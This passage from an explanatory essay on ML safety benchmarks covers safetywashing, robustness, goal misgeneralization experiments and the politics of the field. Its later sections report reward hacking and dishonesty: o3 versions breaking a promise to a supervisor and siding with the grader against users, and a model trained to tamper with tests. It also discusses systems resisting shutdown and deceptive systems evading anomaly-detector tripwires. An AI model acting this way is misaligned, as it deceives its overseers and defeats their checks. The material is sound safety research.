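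Ren and colleagues allow that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they recommend RMS calibration error both for that and for comparing models. For language models, RMS calibration error is less clearly separate from accuracy than their main figure, a correlation of 20.1%, suggests. That figure is for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation was 47.9%, above their own limit for a low correlation.

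### Adversarial text

Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE both contain text that people or programs created to mislead older models such as BERT and RoBERTa. AdvGLUE scores have a 65.5% correlation with general capability, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered GLUE tasks, so the attacks did not reduce that correlation.

With only 26 models, however, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 84% around the 65.5% figure. That interval is too narrow, because eight of the models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and probably share many strengths and weaknesses. The 81.5% for Adversarial NLI is far enough above the 40% limit to remain above it despite this uncertainty.

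By contrast, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with a harmful request, had correlations between −28% and −43% in the same chat models. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests may be more prone to safetywashing than dynamic attacks, but their jailbreak tests also used attacks transferred from a ready-made collection. Another explanation is that a more capable model is more likely to find the right answers to AdvGLUE questions, while jailbreak tests count refusals, and a model can understand a harmful request and still comply.

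### Limits of a correlation across models

A high correlation does not show that a given method only added capability. Ren and colleagues cite AugMix and the paper that introduced DeepAugment as examples of differential progress, although several models in their ImageNet-A comparison used those methods. A few unusual models barely affect a correlation across 63 models. A better way to judge a method is to compare the same network with and without it, or to measure how far models that use it lie above the trend for ordinary models, which is called effective robustness.

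The correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability also depends on how developers have trained their models and which models a researcher tests, even if the benchmark stays the same. If developers give their strongest models the most safety training, a property that took deliberate work will look like a by-product of capability. A researcher could lower the correlation by choosing many weak models with strong safety training.

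Small samples make this worse. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested safety benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between correctly recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing to complete harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The scoring rule also mattered, as it did with calibration. On one benchmark, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of harmless cases that models judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

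Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is a good safety test. A test full of random errors would also have a low correlation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. One bias benchmark, scored by accuracy, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. They also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks with the same subject. ImageNet-A and ImageNet share a format and a set of labels, which may explain part of their agreement.

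### Corruptions and real-world shifts

Ren and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C or WILDS, but they described how corruption research had changed. It began with a metric that controlled for capability, the relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), which measures the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. According to Ren and colleagues, later work drifted towards metrics that correlate more with capability, and this enabled safetywashing.

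Some of the best-known results fit that account. AugMix's headline gain was in mCE, the gain from training on noise was in plain accuracy, and Meta's comparison of DINOv3 with other large models used a corruption score that did not subtract clean error. But there was also a good reason to abandon relative mCE, which penalizes accurate models for having more accuracy to lose. Taori and colleagues had meanwhile introduced effective robustness, which is a better control. Ren and colleagues cite CLIP as the example of the drift, which is an odd choice because CLIP's best-known robustness result compares it with models of equal ImageNet accuracy.

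Miller and colleagues' work on small images comes closest to the missing measurement for corruptions. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under simulated fog almost perfectly, but it predicted accuracy under Gaussian noise much less well. So how much robustness reflects capability may vary by corruption, and a single mCE would hide that. A low mCE partly reflects capability, but ImageNet-C still distinguishes models that ImageNet accuracy does not, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3.

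The WILDS datasets differ even more in how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under distribution shift. On satellite images from later years, it predicted accuracy in the worst region almost perfectly, so a higher worst-region score mostly reflects a more capable model. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it predicted accuracy poorly. CivilComments is the suite's clearest example of differential progress, because balancing toxic and harmless comments in training made the model fairer but slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy.

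### Accuracy and the detection of unknown classes

Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection, which they listed among the areas without well-established benchmarks, although they cite OpenOOD elsewhere. Other researchers had already studied how anomaly detection relates to accuracy. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) reported that detectors based on a network's output seemed to work better when the network was more accurate on known classes, but that Mahalanobis distance did not follow this pattern.

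In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) mainly studied whether a good classifier of known classes is all you need to detect unknown ones. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and used other classes as the unknowns. On small standard datasets, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of this probably came from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits. Across a range of architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of unknown class.

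Their training experiment is stronger evidence than these correlations. They took the ordinary classifier that earlier papers had used as a baseline and trained it better, with more augmentation, a longer schedule and label smoothing, which sets the training targets below 100% confidence. On TinyImageNet, this raised the AUROC for MSP from the published 57.7% to 82.7%, above the 79.3% of the best specialized method in their comparison. Similar training raised another leading method from 78.2% to 82.5%, but its advantage over the improved baseline on the full set of tests almost disappeared.

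Papers on new detection methods often did not report accuracy on the known classes, so readers could not tell how much of a gain came from a better classifier. Ordinary improvements in training could have produced much of the apparent progress on detection in these tests, as with model C.

Vaze and colleagues explained the link through calibration, reasoning that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated and therefore less confident on unknown classes. Ren and colleagues later found almost no relation between RMS calibration error and accuracy in image models, which weakens this explanation. Calibration on known classes also does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones.

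Later studies found a weaker link. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reported a rank correlation of 0.65 across many ImageNet networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reported 0.60 to 0.73 at most levels of difficulty, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of models. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the models differ less. Among those top models, a better predictor was how well a network's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary images.

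*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) held architecture constant by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of anomalies. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, detection improved with accuracy (correlation 0.38). Above that, it declined slightly (correlation −0.08). Most of the models in the lower range had adversarial training, which reduces accuracy, so even the positive correlation may not apply to ordinary improvements in accuracy.

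Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that raise accuracy but compress the network's features, which makes known and unknown classes overlap more. One of these methods, CutMix, had tripled ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A, so the same method can improve results on one kind of unfamiliar image and worsen them on another.

Their results also suggest why the link is strongest for confidence-based detectors. MSP separated anomalies from correctly classified ordinary images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. The AUROC for the whole test is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. On these figures, a classifier with 70% accuracy would get 83.8% and one with 80% accuracy would get 86.1%, even if both responded to anomalies in the same way. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both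 cases, so higher accuracy would not raise its score.

Better classifiers seem to have improved the older detection results, especially for MSP on small datasets, but they no longer seem to improve detection reliably on ImageNet. Choosing a detector that suits the network now seems to matter more. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

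### Whether scale makes separate work unnecessary

Even where a benchmark score only tracks capability, the property it measures may still be valuable. A hospital benefits when a model makes fewer errors on its slides, whether the improvement comes from a robustness method or a larger network.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of *Safetywashing* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, counters that such a property needs no separate safety effort because people who work on capabilities will improve it anyway. It argues that safety researchers should work on problems that would otherwise remain. It adds that if AI comes to automate AI research, little computing power may be set aside for safety, and spending it on goals roughly equivalent to making models more intelligent would be a mistake.

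Some researchers might answer that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems do not require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them.

The counter-reply is convincing for ImageNet-A, where larger networks and more data produced most of the improvement within about a year. It is less convincing for out-of-distribution detection, where further gains in accuracy stopped improving detection, and for use in new hospitals, where accurate models can still fail. It also depends on people deploying the more capable model. Many will use a smaller one because it is cheaper, and distilling models to make them smaller reduced detection performance in the 2020 language tests.

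The summary also says that correlations may change as models improve, and that ideally, training techniques would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If researchers found such a technique and every developer adopted it, the corresponding benchmark would become highly correlated with capability because safety research had succeeded, but no one could tell that from the correlation alone.

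The argument also applies only to benchmarks that researchers try to optimize. The summary excludes diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A similar distinction seems reasonable for deployment. A hospital should test a tumour detector on its own slides before using it, even if the detector's ordinary accuracy would have predicted the result.

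## Capability robustness and objective robustness

A method can make a model more robust without making it more capable on ordinary data, and still do nothing about the failure that most worries alignment researchers, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but uses its competence for the wrong purpose. For this reason, Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness*, a short Alignment Forum post, that robustness has two dimensions.

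### Breaking down and going wrong competently

The post came out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 report about trained models that carry out their own search for actions that serve some objective. The argument has five steps:

1. Training selects a system for its performance on the training distribution, so the system should act competently there and produce the results its designers want.
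2. In a new situation, the system may break and do nothing useful. Or it may competently bring about something its designers did not want.
3. Both failures lower its score on the designers' objective.
4. Competent pursuit of the wrong objective is generally more dangerous. A sufficiently capable system might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down.
5. More robust capabilities are therefore good only as far as the objective is robust too. With some systems, people would be better off if the system became completely confused in new situations.

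Capability robustness is how well a system stays competent under distribution shift, and objective robustness is how well it keeps pursuing the intended goal. Researchers now usually refer to a failure of objective robustness as goal misgeneralization.

The conclusion depends heavily on step four, which Mikulik hedged. A driverless car that becomes confused on a motorway can kill people without having a wrong objective, and accidents were the whole subject of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The step is more convincing for systems that can plan and act over long periods, because they can do more with a wrong objective. The step also requires the system's abilities to carry over to the dangerous situation. For example, a system can't resist a shutdown unless it can still model one there.

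Accuracy on ImageNet-C or a WILDS dataset is a single number, so it cannot distinguish a failure of capability robustness from a failure of objective robustness. Suppose two tumour detectors each score 70% at a new hospital, where half the patches contain tumour. One classifies 40% of the patches correctly and guesses on the rest. The other has learned to detect a shade of stain that was associated with tumour at the training hospitals. It still detects that shade perfectly, but the shade now gives the correct label for only 70% of patches.

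Some tests give a hint about which failure occurred. Guessing on a two-way question gives the right answer about half the time, so a score far below that suggests the model is consistently following a wrong rule. Language models' very low scores on the HANS sentence pairs that broke the shortcut rules fit this pattern. ImageNet-C's corruptions were not designed to set a rival rule against the right one, so a low score there does little to distinguish the two failures.

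A single robustness score is clearly defined as the difference between performance on the designers' objective in familiar and in new situations. But Mikulik conceded that there was not yet an obvious way to measure capability robustness and objective robustness separately.

### The coin at the end of the level

The two failures are easier to tell apart in a video game, where researchers can record where a player goes as well as its score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

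Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without collecting the coin. The reward had been correct throughout training, but running to the right had earned just as much as heading for the coin.

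"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures capability and objective robustness failures separately in the game CoinRun. It counts how often an agent dies or gets stuck, which is a capability failure, and how often it reaches the end of the level but misses a coin that has been moved, which is an objective failure. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was moved in just 2% of the training levels, and moving it in more levels helped further.

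An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they also estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and found almost no such influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. An agent they trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were placed.

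Langosco and colleagues built three other environments:

| Environment | In training | In testing | What the agent did in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

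In Maze I, the agent kept relying on position until the researchers scattered the training cheese over quite a large region around the corner. The amount of variety an agent needs in training evidently depends on the task, so 2% is not a general threshold.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, so half the keys in the test levels were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying.

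The agent in Maze II may not have made a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### A wall that the agent could pass through

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "run to the right" and "run to the wall" as descriptions of what it learned. To test which was right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "run to the right".

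The agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so such a system may not have a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes. They compare two explanations of it:

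$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if a system is pursuing a goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the system is following a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to its surroundings, averaged over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

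They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 7% to paths that mostly wandered at random. This is a modest check, because the researchers generated the paths themselves to imitate each kind of failure. They also acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

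### One agent with both failures, and some language models

An agent that Shah and colleagues examined shows the two dimensions clearly. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it was often accompanied by an expert program that did so. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated skilfully but followed the anti-expert and incurred repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which supports the claim that competently pursuing the wrong goal is worse than being confused, at least in an environment that penalizes wrong choices.

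In another of their environments, an agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became better at cutting, it usually removed every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to cut sustainably. The agent's growing skill caused both the distribution shift and the drop in reward.

Shah and colleagues also gave examples that did not involve reinforcement learning. In one, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which the model's replies requested two unknown values from a user and then gave their sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before the answer. All ten dialogues included questions, so they were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

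InstructGPT is a less certain case. OpenAI trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered a harmful one the same way. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent version of the coin experiment. Language models trained on biased questions, in which A was the correct answer, came to favour that position. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

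The simplest example uses no neural network. A program learns a customer's taste in flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain past bookings. Suppose the true weights are −1, −5 and −3, and the program instead learns 1, −5 and 2:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
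| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight the customer booked. But if the next choice is between two non-stop flights, the learned weights favour the expensive night flight, which the customer would like least.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of these examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does.

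### Whether a classifier has an objective

Shah and colleagues count some familiar failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. The classifier then labelled any picture with snow as a wolf. They say it kept its ability to detect features in an image, but its goal had changed from detecting wolves to detecting snow. They give a similar account of an X-ray classifier that relied on signs of which hospital had taken the picture.

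One could equally say that the classifier was bad at recognizing wolves. Langosco and colleagues studied agents partly because they thought the distinction was hard to draw for classifiers. An agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how its environment works, and its goal to what earns reward there. A classifier only outputs a label, so its behaviour provides much less basis for distinguishing capabilities from goals.

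Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about whether misclassifying a picture can be a capability failure without also being an objective failure. One said it can, arguing that a classifier does not search for ways to achieve an objective. Another replied that the classifier's objective could be described as classifying pandas accurately, which would make the mistake an objective failure. A third suggested a clearer example of a capability failure alone, a robot that plans by searching for actions that score well on a reward its designers wrote down. In a new environment, the search may fail to find a good plan even though the reward is correct.

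Shah and colleagues' definition partly answers this question. They say a model has a capability if it can learn the task quickly with a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization requires a model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave as if it were doing a different one. If the husky classifier needed only a few pictures of wolves on grass to correct itself, it probably already had the features for recognizing wolves, and "wrong goal" would be a reasonable description, whereas "weak skill" would be better if it needed thousands.

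However, some benchmark failures fit neither description. Recomputing ResNet-50's normalization statistics recovered much of its lost accuracy on ImageNet-C without changing its learned weights, so by this definition the network probably already had the capability. But its mistakes on noisy photographs are not obviously the result of doing some other task well.

For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, it may matter little whether an error is called a failure of capability or of objective. The main reason to fear a wrong goal is that a system could use its skill to resist correction, and a classifier that detects snow instead of the animal cannot do this. In either case, the remedy is to collect pictures in which the background does not predict the animal.

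### Reading goals from behaviour

Even for agents, behaviour alone does not determine a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows only the person's behaviour, or policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

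For any policy, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$: the person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: the person wants the opposite, and is perfectly irrational about getting it.

Here $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. In general, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

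Preferring the simplest explanation probably would not rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that these three are close to the simplest possible. They argued, but did not prove, that an explanation most people would accept is probably more complex because it has to specify many particular human biases.

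The CoinRun agent's goal may be to reach the end of the level, or it may be to get the coin, which the agent cannot detect anywhere else. Moving the coin rules out only an agent that seeks the coin competently. Further behavioural tests cannot remove this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, someone asked why two dimensions were better than one if nobody could separate goals from planning. The commenter who had suggested the robot replied that the result only rules out separating them without additional assumptions, and that people have additional information all the time. They can often tell whether a colleague was incompetent or wanted something else, and researchers can test a model by fine-tuning it or changing its prompt. The commenter also wanted to keep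 the distinction because capability failures may disappear as models grow, while alignment failures may get worse.

The reply agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, who concluded that an observer must make what they called normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their conclusion seems right for practical purposes, but it means that any measurement of objective robustness depends on such assumptions. This difficulty also affects a proposal by another commenter, William_S, who suggested measuring capability robustness by inferring a goal from a system's behaviour in the new situation, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. The result depends entirely on whether the inferred goal is right.

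### Training where the goals separate

More recent work avoids some of this difficulty by naming a likely wrong goal in advance and scoring it separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. It calls a maze "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, at the expense of the right one. In these mazes, a competent agent with the wrong goal earns much of the reward for reaching the corner but little of the intended reward, while an incompetent agent earns little of either. Together, the two scores measure capability robustness and objective robustness, but only for a wrong goal that researchers have already thought of.

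The mazes also help explain why ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and one training level in 100 has the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average score, it can stop while the agent still goes to the corner every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which shows that training can end this way but not that it will.

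They instead recommend training against regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward. A second program chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program will pick the levels where doing so causes the most regret. An agent whose worst-case regret is within some small amount of the minimum is provably also within that amount of the best possible score on any mixture of the levels.

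In experiments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, in the corner maze and in a version of Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed only 1%. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner maze. The best of them worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it was given the exact best score for every level, which engineers would rarely know.

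The same method did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests when it used a realistic estimate of the best score. The estimate was the highest score an agent had so far achieved in a level. Agents seldom did well by chance where chests were rare, so the program underestimated their regret in the levels it needed to choose. The method also offers no protection unless engineers can train on distinguishing levels before deployment, and it assumes that the reward is correct in those levels.

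### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One wrong goal a language model might learn is to do whatever the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training, rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model with this goal usually behaves like one that follows its developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

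They first chose coding habits with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They then trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is single quotation marks, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

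If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe an opposing party because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. The invented documents never describe a model following either preference, so the copies have no example to imitate.

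Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, the gap changed much less, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing the documents' contents.

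*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a further experiment, on honesty, in which a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The table shows the paper's figures for how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believing the reverse |
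|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned any of these beliefs. The large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the same documents, leadership wanted the task finished. With that belief, the late version would have scored better than the early one on an ordinary honesty test, although the late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted.

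To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on tasks it could pass by tampering with the tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a similar pair based on another company's model, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

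Comparisons between versions of one model are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap. The upward trend comes from one training run, and a low score on a new model might only mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. The method also assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs but not its goals, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated tasks, which would have been one way to check this.

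The documents also set the grader against only three other parties, and another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might be stronger than any of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. A large grader gap would not necessarily distinguish these motivations from reward-seeking.

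Goals can also change while a system is in use. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, study whether an agent keeps to its assigned objective when it works for a long time without supervision. They point out that such drift is hard to measure because it may be gradual and change behaviour only subtly.

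## Whether the safety framing broadened the field or diverted it from alignment

Benchmarks that cannot distinguish a confused system from a competent one with the wrong goal might still help alignment indirectly, by drawing more people into safety research. Hendrycks promoted this kind of work partly for that reason. Sceptics answered that industry would improve robustness anyway. A broad "safety" label can also make it seem that many people are working on problems that are neglected. People in this dispute often conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the benchmark work was useful, that it deserved to be called safety research, and that it took effort away from alignment.

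### Recruiting machine learning researchers

Hendrycks explained the strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, when it covered *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, because he thought the job needed thousands of people making many small improvements. He expected few of them to join an agenda that was only about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so he planned to attract them with interesting problems and prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments". He also thought that researchers who would not work on existing risks would be even harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones.

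The paper therefore avoided the term AGI and mostly hinted at existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of forum posts, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of these risks. The post supplied the arguments the paper had left out. *Natural Adversarial Examples* does not mention AI safety, but this is weak evidence about why Hendrycks worked on it, because he had gone into AI to reduce existential risk. His co-authors may have had other reasons.

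In the series, Woodside and Hendrycks also argued that the effort should produce benchmarks, because machine learning researchers tend to make steady progress once a problem has a metric that anyone can try to improve. They also expected datasets to outlast methods. A safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still used in 2022, they argued, but could have built a lasting dataset or recruited students who later became professors. Computer vision was a good place to recruit, since its main conference drew about ten times as many citations as the main robotics conference.

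The benchmarks' history supports this only in part. Researchers still use WILDS, but larger models closed most of the gap on ImageNet-A within about a year, and training on web-scale data exposed models to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

It is also unclear whether people who come for the interesting problems ever move on to the less familiar risks. A later course on machine learning safety ran into this difficulty. One reader complained that it gave few concrete accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe and did not distinguish capability robustness from objective robustness. Another replied that the course also had to serve people who cared only about the technical content, and that stressing existential risk might put them off.

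### Anomaly detectors as tripwires

Of the subjects the benchmarks cover, anomaly detection received the most ambitious existential-risk argument. Woodside and Hendrycks suggested that a detector could act as a watchdog that catches rogue AI systems early, or as a tripwire for a system that nobody yet considers safe. It could also stop an agent from taking unprecedented actions. In their formula, risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, so a detector that halved people's exposure to a dangerous system would halve the risk even if the system stayed just as dangerous.

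They also listed objections, without necessarily agreeing with them. An alarm might come only when a system is already unstoppable. Detecting deception does not make a system inclined to be honest. Better detection could help a totalitarian government. And more intelligent models might find anomalies easily, making special research unnecessary. They answered only the last objection, saying it was hard to believe that even a superintelligence would notice every rare event or new kind of misuse the moment it began.

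A tripwire would have to compare a system's plans or actions with acceptable ones, which is very different from detecting unfamiliar photographs. A deceptive system might also make its actions look ordinary on purpose, whereas nobody designed the anomalies in OpenOOD to evade detection. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged that researchers had paid little attention to anomalies designed to do so. Later experiments found that sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors were ineffective at catching goal misgeneralization, and that a simple heuristic did better. A tripwire is reasonable to try to build, but a high AUROC on images is very weak evidence that anyone can build one.

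The existential-risk argument for robustness fits most of the benchmarks even less well. The post's only entry under robustness concerns adversarial attacks. Woodside and Hendrycks imagined one AI system scoring how well an outcome matches human values while another tries to maximize the score. The second system could exploit any weakness in the first, much as an attacker exploits a classifier. Benchmarks that use simulated fog or slides from a new hospital don't test for this, because nothing in them is searching for the model's weak points.

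In the newsletter, Hendrycks repeated the paper's warning that rare events could lead a powerful agent to pursue the wrong goal. That warning concerns natural distribution shift, but a classifier's accuracy does not measure this kind of failure.

### Whether companies would have done it anyway

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten fields on how much they would help prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. The table lists five of the fields with their scores out of ten.

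| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave the low score mainly because a company can't sell a product that fails outside the laboratory, so it will pay for robustness research whether or not anyone calls it safety. Critch also expected that progress on robustness would mostly lead to earlier deployment.

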